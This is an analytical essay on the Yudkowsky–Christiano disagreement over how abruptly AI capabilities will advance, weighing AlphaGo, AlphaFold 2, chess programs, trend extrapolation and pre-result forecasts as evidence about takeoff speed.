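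Protein folding gives Yudkowsky some support. The problem was famous, the data were public, and a working method needed little computing power, yet for years no company built one. Christiano's best answer is that the commercial value was small, so not investing was no mistake. He had said that large jumps in neglected areas usually reach levels of performance that are not very important, and that this is closely connected with the neglect.

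This answer is hardest to apply to AI that improves AI. Christiano agreed that if work on such systems resembled AlphaZero, progress would be extremely fast. He also accepted that a takeoff could speed up if, close to the end, AI that improves itself went from a project of a few individuals to a $10 billion project at Google within a few years. He thought this unlikely, because a system that did even part of the work of AI researchers would already be valuable enough to attract money. Yudkowsky expected early versions to be too incomplete to be worth much, in which case investors would have little reason to fund them before one suddenly worked.

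## What each side inferred, and where to draw the boundary of a field

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what a jump like that of DeepMind's Go programs implies for the rest of AI. They largely agree about what the programs did. Christiano eventually estimated the jump at about ten years, and Yudkowsky never offered a different figure.

### The argument from precursors

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, but disagrees that its effects will be nearly as large. He wrote that a precursor may have 19 of a technology's 20 critical insights without having 95% of its ability. And an AI with 95% of the ability needed to get around some obstacle may achieve nothing. On this view, ability can jump after a small advance in technology, and so can effects on the world after a small gain in ability.

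He often used nuclear chain reactions as an example. Neutrons released by one generation of splitting atoms go on to split the next. If each generation has $k$ times as many neutrons as the one before, then after $n$ generations

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with $k = 0.999$ shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with $k = 1.001$ grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in $k$ decides whether the reaction dies out or runs away, yet an engineer comparing the two piles part by part would see almost no difference. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI starts to improve AI.

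AlphaGo was his example from AI itself. Matrix multiplication, the standard components of neural networks and training on Google's chips all came before it, so AlphaGo added only a little to existing technology. He wrote that someone could list its technical precursors in a smooth sequence, but that they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength. He argued similarly that the pieces of AlphaFold 2 had precedents scattered across AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them without an earlier example to copy.

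The record in Go supports him. Facebook's program of late 2015 had a policy network as accurate as AlphaGo's but no value network, and it was about 1,000 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo on a single machine. Hardware and tuning account for part of that gap, but DeepMind's own tests also support him. When AlphaGo judged positions with rollouts only, it was about 470 points weaker than when it used both rollouts and the value network. With the value network only, it was about 710 points weaker.

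Those tests also show how much one ingredient contributed. At the earlier rate of 200 Elo points a year, the gaps equal roughly two and a half and three and a half years of progress. That is a real break, but AlphaGo was still a strong program without its value network, whereas in the reactor a tiny change determines whether the chain reaction can sustain itself.

His argument is weaker for AlphaFold 2. Both versions of AlphaFold learned from related sequences and measured structures, but DeepMind replaced most of the design between the two versions, including the step that turns distances into a shape. The two systems have nearly everything in common if matrix multiplication counts as an ingredient, but if only the parts designed for proteins count, AlphaFold 2 was largely new, and a large change in technology produced a large change in accuracy. There is no standard way to count ingredients,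 so "95% of the technology" has no precise meaning.

In their first conversation, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about the right training trick. Christiano replied that this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best system in a field, because the leaders have already found the easy improvements. In Go, the leaders had not yet found them. Very small teams wrote the leading programs of 2014, and adding a neural network made those programs much stronger. Christiano's answer therefore depends on how hard the leaders have been trying.

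Yudkowsky gave even more weight to human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for that effect, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Similarly, he thinks that features of a technology often change abruptly when nobody is trying to improve them, but that the features that matter most usually do not.

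### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky suggested that one basic question was whether AGI is more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a whole industry, and Christiano agreed that this described their disagreement. An innovation here is something new that a small group achieves where few others have worked, while an industry is many people improving something bit by bit. Christiano thinks innovations rarely have big effects at first, and that they attract money and turn into industries as they become important.

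He argued that many people will work on anything that is obviously very valuable, and that where people spend a lot and the results matter, progress is mostly gradual by most measures. AI that transforms the economy is obviously valuable, so he expected gradual progress towards it unless there was a particular reason to think otherwise. He accepted that there were such reasons for nuclear weapons: nuclear fuel holds vastly more energy than chemical explosives, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and wars depend heavily on explosive power. He thought nobody had given comparable reasons for AI, and he did not find Yudkowsky's comparison with chain reactions convincing.

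On this view, AlphaGo was an innovation, but not a surprising one. Christiano said DeepMind had plugged neural networks into existing Go algorithms in almost the most straightforward way. He would have been surprised if AlphaGo had failed, AlphaZero had worked, and the result had mattered, for example by making AI much better at programming.

Christiano expected a project's gains to depend on its size relative to all earlier work in the field. A team whose project is larger than all that work combined can improve a field enormously. A small team needs luck or unusual talent, and needs more of it as the field grows. AlexNet and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most later language models, were both large gains made by groups that were small relative to their fields. He thought the transformer's gain was much smaller than AlexNet's and that later ones would be smaller still.

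He then found that the transformer had improved machine translation more than he had expected. It needed roughly a hundredth of the training compute to match earlier systems for English to German, and a tenth for English to French. He called this evidence against his view. He said the same of protein folding, though he considered it weak evidence and did not think such surprises were getting bigger. I think these concessions damage his view more than AlphaGo does, because translation was already a commercial product.

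Cotra described the disagreement in terms of the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903. In Christiano's view, AI has already had its equivalent, with something like AlexNet, and is now in the decades when engineers turned a barely usable aeroplane into an airline industry. In Yudkowsky's view, the equivalent is AGI, and everything so far belongs to the history of travel before aeroplanes. AlphaGo cannot settle the disagreement, because it could be either an early product of a technology that already worked or a sign of how abruptly the next one will arrive.

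### Value against cost

Christiano wanted to avoid long arguments about whether a field was crowded, such as whether Zen counted as serious competition when one programmer had done most of the work. He used money as the measure instead, and applied the test he had used for AlphaFold 2. Under that test, research should surprise us only if it is worth far more than it cost, and a tenfold return shouldn't surprise us in a case picked for its success.

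The allowance for picked cases is reasonable. If ten teams each spend $10 million, nine fail, and the tenth makes something worth $100 million, the winner's return is tenfold but the group only breaks even. With a hundredfold return, the group would have made a profit even if 90 similar projects had failed, so other investors would have had a reason to enter the field earlier.

By this test AlphaGo is no surprise, whatever its Elo rating, because there is hardly any market for a superhuman Go program. AlphaFold 2 comes closer to being one. If it cost DeepMind $100 million, including salaries and failed experiments, it would have to be worth well over $1 billion to surprise Christiano. At $100,000 per structure, $1 billion would pay for measuring 10,000 of the more than 200 million structures that DeepMind has since predicted. Biologists would not have paid to measure most of those, but they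 might eventually have paid for 10,000.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI to pass the test before it is too late. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will stop most AI from earning much, and that a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless economically. A company could then build a system able to end the world without any earlier system having made a fortune. Christiano said the main thing he learned from their first conversation was that Yudkowsky did not really predict sudden leaps in earnings. So the absence of such leaps is weak evidence about which of them is right.

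### The objection about boundaries

When MIRI published the log of the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a reader objected in the comments that Christiano's prediction depends on how one draws the boundary of a field. Small startups sometimes beat large companies at something very profitable. A defender of Christiano can say that nobody else was working on the startup's problem, but that doesn't explain why the field should be that problem and not software in general. Similarly, few people were trying to build aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was a fairly crowded field.

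The objector then imagined how someone could defend Christiano after a sudden takeoff, by saying that AI had been a crowded field but the breakthrough came from "Technology X", which only one small group had worked on. A theory that can accommodate this outcome afterwards did not rule it out beforehand. One might answer that transformative AI will have to be good at science, and that many people already build AI for science. The objector asked why the field should be defined that way. Christiano's supporters may have separate reasons for thinking that existing methods will be enough, but then those reasons support the forecast, and the rule about crowded fields adds little.

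Yudkowsky had raised much the same problem a week before that conversation. He said that Christiano's forecast requires a world-ending system to be in the middle of the technologies that already earn trillions. If it were on the outskirts, he argued, a modest sum might be the first serious money anyone had spent there. Christiano agreed that his forecast required something like this, though he thought they could define it more precisely. He thought the system was unlikely to be on the outskirts, because a method that helped with general problem-solving would surely help with the other things people do with machine learning.

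Several people replied to the objector, including Christiano.

**Broad fields average out jumps.** Another reader saw no problem, since Christiano's model predicts that progress will look jumpier in more narrowly defined fields. If a field has 100 equally important parts and one of them jumps ahead by ten years, the whole field advances by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. This reader also thought that the relevant scale for a takeoff was the whole world's output, and that no startup had gone from nothing to a trillion dollars within a decade.

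The objector found the point about averaging helpful but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project may have been a small jump in military technology averaged over all its branches, but that one branch mattered enormously. If a few parts are far more important than the rest, a properly weighted average will still jump when one of them does. The objector also suspected that incremental progress attracts researchers rather than resulting from their numbers. Fields with many small, profitable improvements draw crowds because ordinary researchers can contribute and get paid for it. The size of the crowd would then reflect what progress is like now and be weak evidence about whether a big idea is coming. Computer Go fits this account. Before 2006, faster processors helped little and nobody could write a good rule for judging positions, so there was not much for a crowd to do.

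Christiano replied that a new idea normally performs worse than the old technology at first and takes work to catch up. In a small field, nobody notices the new idea until it overtakes the old technology. In a large one, people start to invest heavily well before that point, as they did with solar power, digital computers and early cars. An observer can then plot the progress of both and estimate when the curves will cross.

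In another commenter's more exact version, people could predict the crossing at least three years before transformative AI. The amount of notice before DeepMind's systems varied by field. In Go, the first strong neural-network results came in December 2014, thirteen months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. In chess, Giraffe appeared about two years before AlphaZero. In protein structure prediction, Xu's group used an image-recognition network four years before AlphaFold 2, and the first AlphaFold came two years before it. Only protein structure prediction had at least three years' notice, and even there the experts were surprised. Christiano would expect the shortest notice in Go, the least crowded of the three fields. The order of the other two fits less well, because chess programs had improved faster through open competition.

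Christiano admitted that a project can look like a jump to outsiders but not to insiders if a company puts perhaps 20 person-years into it before announcing it. The AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people for about two years, so DeepMind had probably put in 30 person-years or more. Christiano thought such surprises were already becoming rarer.

The objector agreed that a new idea tends to change the rate of progress rather than the current record, but argued that a trend projected without allowing for future ideas will still be wrong after the next one arrives, and that software goes from idea to working product faster than most technologies. Someone else replied that new ideas often just keep an existing trend going. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of techniques that each run out and give way to another.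 One could measure how often a new idea changes a trend, but nobody in the exchange had done so.

Another reader said that the comparison should include all startups, not just the winners. Something would be wrong with Christiano's model if startups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, but 10% after all the failures would be a normal reward for risk. The reader thought the first transformative AI might still resemble a hit game from a tiny studio, although much of the economy does not work that way.

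The objector did not think this answered the point, because investors can expect smooth progress on average across possible outcomes even if actual progress comes in leaps. A lottery syndicate, for example, has steady expected winnings but a very uneven bank balance. For someone worried about a single takeoff, the actual path matters more than the average.

People cite AlphaGo because it succeeded spectacularly, but DeepMind used almost the same method in chess, and its program there was ahead of trend by about a year at most. Anyone who treats AlphaGo as a typical result of that method should count the chess result too.

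### Go within different boundaries

Whether Go counts as a sudden jump depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the field. The table uses ten years for Go and one for chess, and the weights are only illustrative.

| What counts as the field | Years ahead of trend | By AI Impacts' ten-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Go programs | about 10 | borderline |
| Go and chess programs, weighted equally | about 5½ | no discontinuity |
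| Go and chess, with chess weighted ten times as heavily for its longer and busier history | about 2 | no discontinuity |
| Neural networks that play Go | about ½ | no discontinuity |
| Machine learning, with Go as one of 100 equal tasks | about 0.1 | no discontinuity |

The row for neural networks comes from an argument Christiano expected to have with Yudkowsky. Christiano would say that AlphaGo Zero was not really above the deep learning trend, if one extended that trend backwards. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody had been measuring the trend and that one cannot invent it in retrospect. Christiano would reply that nobody had measured it because neural networks had been worse than ordinary Go programs until about two years earlier, and a slightly better Go program was not worth a huge effort.

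Networks without search gained six or seven grades in the year to late 2015, or about 1,500 Elo points at DeepMind's conversion rate. The final AlphaGo Zero came just under two years later and was roughly 3,600 points above the best of these networks, Facebook's. At 1,500 points a year, it was about half a year ahead of the trend. This calculation is seriously flawed because it relies on a single year of progress and compares networks playing alone with a program that also searched. Still, an observer who extrapolated this trend in November 2015 would have expected programs far stronger than Lee Sedol by 2017.

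Measured against machine learning as a whole, AlphaGo Zero's training compute was a larger break from trend than its playing strength.

The right boundary depends on the question. Zen's programmer needed to know what could happen to Go programs, and those programs made ten years' worth of progress in a few years. Someone forecasting the abilities of AI in general could treat Go as one task among many. For takeoff, the question is whether progress in AI that improves AI will look like progress on one narrow task or like the average across many tasks. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about this, and no measurement of Go can settle it.

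One advantage of the narrow boundary over the others is that people drew it in advance. Grace's 2013 report treated Go as a field of its own, and AI Impacts later listed Go programs as a separate case to check. Anyone who chooses a wider boundary now, knowing the result, can be accused of hindsight.

Christiano's side also has to draw the boundary the same way in every case. Neglect explains DeepMind's win in protein structure prediction only if one counts the effort behind the best single program, not the effort of the whole field. If Christiano then calls AI crowded by counting everyone who works on it, he has changed the rule. He can avoid this by using the narrower count for AI too, since the leading laboratories already put very large teams and budgets into single systems. His forecast then depends on how much the leaders spend on the crucial design, not on the size of the industry.

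### How far one case should move the estimate

AI Impacts thought that one jump among many lines of AI research should change the expected rate of jumps only a little, and would not give reason to expect a jump in any other particular area.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose earlier evidence, worth $m$ trends, puts the share of trends that contain a jump at $p$. Then someone examines $n$ new trends and finds jumps in $k$ of them. A reasonable new estimate is

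$$p' = \frac{m\,p + k}{m + n}$$

Nuño Sempere estimated that about 24% of historical technologies had a discontinuity. If that figure is based on 38 trends, the number AI Impacts studied, one new case hardly changes it. If most of those technologies are weak evidence about AI, they might together count as only four relevant trends, and one new case would change the figure much more.

| New evidence | If earlier evidence is worth 38 trends | If it is worth 4 trends |
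|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% |
| One trend, with a jump | 26% | 39% |
| Three trends, two with a jump | 27% | 42% |
| Ten trends, one with a jump | 21% | 14% |

In the row with two jumps in three, Go and protein folding count as jumps and chess as smooth. That is generous to Yudkowsky, because both jumps are close to the ten-year threshold and people chose these cases because they were dramatic. The last row fits AI Impacts' situation better. One jump in ten records is a lower rate than the starting estimate, so the estimate falls.

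Much of the later discussion was in effect about how large $m$ should be. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the sizes of ships or the lengths of bridges should bear on whether a compact algorithm for human-level reasoning exists, since that is a fact about computation. Yudkowsky compared the method to asking, at the dawn of humanity, how often earlier adaptations had helped animals in many environments at once. Cotra answered that AI Impacts was asking how often somebody finds a cheap, huge improvement in something that many people are already trying hard to improve. That question applies to AI too, and it doesn't assume that AI resembles bridges. Shulman added that a sudden takeoff would require such a jump to happen just as AI began to speed up its own development, which is less likely than either event alone.

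The reader who raised the boundary problem sided with Bensinger, arguing that if the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could have destroyed the world, that world's economic history would look much like ours. Nobody could have judged the danger by comparing the collider's cost with world output. Christiano replied that he was forecasting smooth improvement in AI's performance, not saying that AI was safe. His reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why past economic trends should settle what a new algorithm can do.

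Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the 24% was too high a starting point for AI. Nuclear weapons drew on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable coming in AI. AI researchers had also had some sixty years to find the easy improvements, and Yudkowsky's forecast requires a jump specifically around human-level ability. Shah thought these points might lower the estimate to about 5%, before allowing for the chance that the whole approach was mistaken.

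A single case would be stronger evidence if it met the condition AI Impacts set, a jump of at least ten years in something people had already worked hard on. Go met or nearly met the ten-year threshold, but not much effort had gone into it. More work had gone into AlphaFold 2's field, but its jump is less certain. A clearer case would need a long record, many competing teams and substantial funding. Chess roughly had these, and AlphaZero was about a year ahead there.

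Christiano proposed looking at how much of a field's overall progress comes from ideas that are hard to predict or that come from small groups, and how much comes from scaling up and steady refinement. He expected the share from surprising ideas to shrink as AI grew. If that share stayed the same while spending rose a hundredfold, it would be stronger evidence against his view than AlphaGo is, because he could no longer attribute the surprises to a lack of effort.

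## What people forecast before the results

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose most of their baselines after they knew the results. A forecast recorded before the results is better evidence, because its author could not adjust it to fit them. Several such forecasts survive for Go, though few used a measured trend. Fewer survive for protein structure prediction.

### Forecasts for Go from 1997 to 2015

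After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, Go became the standard example of a game that computers could not play. In *Notch one more for computers*, the blogger Wei quotes a New York Times article from that summer: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go".

People closer to the field were more hopeful. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* describes how, in 1997, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when a program would reach 1 dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher who was about 1 dan, thought the guesses for 1 dan were too optimistic. He bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011, and won.

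In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, wrote that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie within that time, in May 2017, but not by the brute-force search that Deep Blue had used and Hsu expected.

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, made the clearest forecast from a trend. In 2011 he extrapolated from the recent progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage reported this in 2016 and noted that Yamashita was only one year off.

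Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was more cautious. In March 2014, just after his program played the 9-dan professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, a *Wired* reporter asked him when a program would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions, and he mentioned no trend. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui nineteen months later.

In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, Go* that progress had slowed over the past few years but that programs would "eventually" match the best professionals, without giving a date. They had developed Fuego, which beat a world-class professional on a small 9 by 9 board in 2009. In their experience, it was best to skip evaluating positions entirely and to add a little Go knowledge to the random rollouts. Fifteen months after the article, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui with a program that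 included a value network, which evaluates positions.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Year implied | Used a trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | New York Times article | perhaps a hundred years | about 2097 | no |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | within ten years | by 2017 | partly, the growth of computing power |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | four years | 2015 | yes |
| March 2014 | Rémi Coulom | "maybe ten years" | about 2024 | none mentioned |
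| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | about a decade | about 2024 | yes, one dan a year |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | "eventually" | none | no |
| early 2015 | Michael Bowling | at most five years | by 2020 | none mentioned |

The philosopher Bostrom's forecast, in his book *Superintelligence*, was conditional on programs continuing to improve at the same rate. At a conference, Brundage asked Bowling, who had led the team that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program.

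When DeepMind announced AlphaGo, it wrote in *Nature* that people had thought the feat at least a decade away. Coulom and Bostrom had thought so. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, and he thought such claims rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He added that he and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Game AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress in Go. Christiano was blunter in 2021, telling Yudkowsky that one expert with a really bad forecast, whom DeepMind's marketing department had managed to find, should not change his view so much.

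Brundage's examples also have a weakness, because people are more likely to remember and repeat forecasts that turned out well. He published Bowling's answer in March 2016, after the news that AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Yamashita's forecast may have the same problem, because nobody has counted how many others extrapolated the same trend and got it wrong.

### The weeks before the match with Lee Sedol

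Forecasting sites give a better record of opinion in early 2016. Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities, had a question on whether a program would beat a top human player at Go that year. The median forecast was around 30% before DeepMind's announcement in January and rose to about 90% afterwards. The 30% already reflected some inside information, since Hassabis had hinted at a breakthrough.

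Shortly before the match with Lee, Metaculus users gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning. Users of Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, gave it 65% the day before the first game, and their forecast had been fairly stable since early February.

Yudkowsky recalled a much lower number in the log of his conversation with Christiano and Cotra. He said that superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee and that he had not disagreed. As the match approached, he became nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it. He said this was because he had lost confidence in the superforecasters, not because he expected AlphaGo to win. In 2017 he wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

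A reader of the log cited the two sites' figures and called the 20% false. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can forecast on those sites and that he was remembering the superforecasters, linking to one forecaster's comment as an example. He may be right, but one comment cannot establish a group's average, so the 65% is much better documented. He may instead have been remembering the forecasts from before the announcement.

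The difference affects how badly forecasters did, but a single match says little about anyone's skill. If two forecasters seem equally reliable, and one says 65% while the other says 20%, AlphaGo's victory favours the first by

$$\frac{0.65}{0.20} = 3.25$$

to one. The chance that the first is the better forecaster rises from 50% to about 76%, assuming that one of them has the right method.

Just before the match, Brundage published his own forecast, which gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. This was partly because more thinking time would bring it close to Lee's rating, and partly because Hassabis seemed confident and knew how much the program had improved since October.

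The larger surprise had come in January. In 2016 Yudkowsky described the victory over Fan Hui as a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. By Christiano's rate of 200 Elo points a year, that version of AlphaGo was only two or three years ahead of the trend, and DeepMind's programs did not reach ten years ahead until the final AlphaGo Zero, which was just over 2,000 points stronger. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that most of his shock had come from the Fan Hui result and relatively little from the match with Lee. AlphaGo Zero surprised him less than the first AlphaGo because by then it had a precedent.

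### What the trend in Go would have predicted

Programs' ranks on KGS and their handicap games against professionals were public, so a forecaster could have extrapolated from them. The next table uses them to estimate when a program would reach 9 dan on computer-go.info's scale, roughly the level of the best professionals. It compares three rates of improvement, taken from the handicap matches up to 2012, Grace's estimate for three decades, and Zen's fast rise on KGS.

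| Date of forecast | Best program | Stones still to gain | At 0.75 stones a year | At 1 stone a year | At 1.33 stones a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2011 | 4 dan | 5 | early 2018 | mid-2016 | early 2015 |
| March 2012 | 5½ dan | 3½ | late 2016 | late 2015 | late 2014 |
| end of 2014 | 5½ dan | 3½ | late 2019 | mid-2018 | mid-2017 |

The fastest rate in the first row gives almost the same date as Yamashita's forecast. He was partly lucky, because programs hardly improved from 2012 to 2015 and AlphaGo then made up the shortfall. Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have revised his estimate because of the slowdown if he had repeated the exercise a year before AlphaGo. On these figures, a careful forecaster at the end of 2014 would have predicted 2017 to 2019. AlphaGo therefore beat Lee one to four years early, which agrees with Brundage's "a few years ahead of schedule".

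Brundage also doubted that any extrapolation made in those years would have given ten years or more. Bostrom's did, even though it used the same rate of one dan a year that gives mid-2018 in the table. The most likely explanation is that Bostrom counted professional grades as if they were as far apart as amateur ones. A program at amateur 5 dan would then need two more amateur grades and nine professional ones, which takes eleven years at one a year. Professional grades are only about a third of a stone each, so a forecaster could have the right trend and still be several years out.

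A forecast based on Elo ratings would have given a later date than one based on handicap stones. The gap between Crazy Stone and Lee was about 1,600 points, or eight years at Christiano's rate, so a forecaster starting from 2012 would have expected a program to reach Lee's level in 2020. But Crazy Stone's rating came from DeepMind's own tests, which DeepMind published only when it announced AlphaGo. Before then, the obvious public measures were ranks and handicaps.

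All of these estimates are about when a program would match the best players. None implied that the best program would be rated some 1,500 points above Lee by October 2017. Someone could have predicted programs far above his level from the neural networks of 2014 and 2015, but only by extrapolating from a single year of progress.

### Forecasts for protein structure prediction

AlQuraishi's essay of December 2018, which put accurate fine detail in the late 2020s, is the most useful forecast from a competitor.

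From early 2019, Metaculus users put the chance of a protein-folding breakthrough by 2031 at more than 80%. An 80% chance spread evenly over twelve years implies about a 13% chance by the end of 2020. The forecasters were therefore right to expect a breakthrough but probably surprised by how soon it came. This comparison is loose because AlphaFold 2 did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough.

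Someone extrapolating from the CASP scores available after 2018 could have made the following forecasts for the hardest proteins, all starting from the first AlphaFold's score of 58.

| Earlier trend | GDT points a year | Forecast for 2020 | Year the trend reaches 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2018 | 3.2 | 64 | 2027 |
| 2012–2016 | 5.0 | 68 | 2024 |
| 2012–2018 | 6.3 | 71 | 2023 |
| 2014–2018 | 9.0 | 76 | 2021 |

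AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, 11 points above the highest of these forecasts. The forecast in the last row comes closest because its trend starts in 2014, just before two rounds of rapid progress, but a forecaster would have needed a reason to ignore the earlier years. The trend did better than Coulom's judgment in Go, but in protein structure prediction AlQuraishi's judgment and every version of the trend were too low.

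Experts' reactions in 2020 suggest that few had expected so much progress so soon. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved". Andrei Lupas, one of that year's assessors, said that AlphaFold 2's prediction had allowed his laboratory to work out a structure it had been trying to determine for a decade. These remarks are good evidence that experts were surprised, but not of how surprised they were. AlQuraishi is more informative because he had published numbers two years earlier.

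### Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight

In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that people can always tell a story afterwards about how normal and predictable AlphaGo was. He did not remember the AI field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that a Go program would beat 8-dan professionals that year and become world champion the year after. He thought people arrange the past neatly in hindsight and expect the future to be equally neat, although people in the past were often surprised.

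Nobody on record announced a date like that, but some people expected computers to win soon. Chessprogramming wiki lists an MIT Technology Review article with the headline "Why Neural Networks Look Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players". It was published in December 2014, thirteen months before DeepMind's announcement, in response to Clark and Storkey's network. The same page shows that Yamashita posted about their paper on the computer Go mailing list that month. Readers of these reports knew that a new method was improving quickly, but not how soon someone would spend heavily on it.

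Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano was on record before the match as predicting that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. He said that such a prediction would have been impressive and would have persuaded him that AI was more regular than he had found it. Christiano proposed searching his old comments for mentions of Go, and the conversation moved on. Christiano maintained that people had made the same arguments about Go before the result. His graph of progress in Go predated AlphaGo, but that does not show he used it to forecast the match.

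Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether he thought Christiano's method would have picked the wrong trend in the past. Yudkowsky said he mainly suspected that Christiano would have looked at a different, less informative trend. His example was *Mind Children*, a 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky remembered it as predicting human-level AI around 2010, while Christiano remembered about 2030.

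In his book, Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would match the power of a human brain before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Yudkowsky thought this ambiguity was the trouble with forecasting from trends, because later readers can pick whichever date came closer and conclude that the method worked. Christiano thought the book's tone clearly favoured the later date, but agreed that there was no good reason in advance to focus on cheap computers.

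The complaint is partly right about Christiano's figures for Go, because the KGS ranks, handicap matches and Elo ratings give different dates. It is weaker against the general claim that someone following the trend would have expected computers to win within a few years, since all nine dates in the Go table fall between 2014 and 2019.

### Who had the better record

Christiano objected most strongly to Yudkowsky's claim that events such as AlphaGo had repeatedly surprised people like Christiano. He argued that if their methods led to the same predictions about everything before the final stage of AI development, then neither method had a better record, and Yudkowsky could not use AlphaGo to dismiss his reasoning. Otherwise, Yudkowsky should be able to name something he would predict differently. Christiano said that trend extrapolation works extraordinarily well compared with other ways of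 forecasting, and offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose.

Yudkowsky expected some trends to break but could not say which, just as he could not have picked Go in 2015. He therefore wanted to bet on upward breaks across a portfolio of trends, if Christiano would offer him long odds. He also said that he and Christiano both tended to start from the forecasts a superforecaster would make, which left them little to bet on in the near term.

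A portfolio would have been a fair test, but Go alone cannot stand in for it. Suppose that in 2015 someone listed 20 trends in AI, that one forecaster gave each a 20% chance of a sharp upward break, and that another gave each 5%. The probability of exactly $k$ breaks, if the trends are independent, is

$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{20-k}$$

If Go is the only trend to break, the probability of that result is about 6% for the first forecaster and 38% for the second, who expected fewer breaks, so it favours the second by more than six to one. If three trends break, the probabilities are about 21% and 6%, which favours the first by more than three to one. Whether AlphaGo supports Yudkowsky therefore depends on how many comparable trends did not break, and nobody listed the comparable trends in advance.

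In a reply to Christiano on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that he had come off better than Hanson in their debate, and he praised Hassabis for predicting that he could conquer Go and then doing so. Hassabis's forecast was bold and correct, though he led the project that made it come true. Yudkowsky had expected that AI could improve quickly, but he had not predicted that this would happen in Go. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, wrote that the timing of AlphaGo was an important surprise to Yudkowsky and many others there.

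Other readers later argued about what counts as a track record. One wanted a long series of forecasts with stated probabilities, which a site could score, because general remarks leave too much room for interpretation. Bensinger answered that this standard would exclude nearly everyone's record, including the failed predictions that critics cite against Yudkowsky. He thought a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would provide perhaps 1 to 10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AGI.

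Bensinger is right that people learn about each other's judgment in ways other than scored forecasts. But this argument is about whether trends break more often than Christiano expects, and people can answer that kind of question with scored forecasts. When they argued about AlphaGo in 2021, neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could point to a scored forecast of his own from before the Fan Hui result.

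## Predictions made in 2021 and how they have turned out

People arguing about AlphaGo in the autumn of 2021 made several forecasts about later AI, four of which are specific enough to check in October 2026. These four cover how fast AI passes human ability, how smoothly it improves, how much money is invested in it and how much it earns, and whether it could win gold at a school mathematics competition.

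### Crossing the human range

On 21 September 2021 Christiano and Cotra pressed Yudkowsky for a forecast that would distinguish his view from theirs. He offered a weak prediction that the time AI takes to get from "just started to be able to do Narrow Thing" to "blew past upper end of human ability" would "continue to get shorter", as he thought it had from chess to Go. A week earlier Christiano had said that AI would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", so the two seemed to disagree.

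Whether Go supports Yudkowsky's view depends on where the range of human ability starts. Grace starts it at beginner level and finds that Go programs took more than thirty years to cross it. Chess programs took around forty years to beat the world champion, so by that measure Go was somewhat faster, but both games took decades.

The difference is larger near the top. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, reached the rank of master in 1983, fourteen years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Zen reached 5 dan in Go in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ), five or six years before AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie. Master and 5 dan are only roughly comparable, but the difference between the two intervals is too large for that to matter much. Christiano said in the same conversation that computers had taken decades to go from strong amateur to best human level in both games, which was wrong for Go.

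Readers of a 2025 MIRI essay on AI risk had a similar argument. One suggested that Go programs had "instantly" gone from being useless as training partners to outclassing any human partner. Another replied that Zen had been stronger than most hobbyists for years, and that by 2014 even aspiring professionals could learn from it. Lee Sedol still thought he could beat AlphaGo after it beat Fan Hui, and the second reader thought Lee was probably right at the time. This reader also argued that if strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, someone would have built them earlier and the climb to the top would probably have taken longer.

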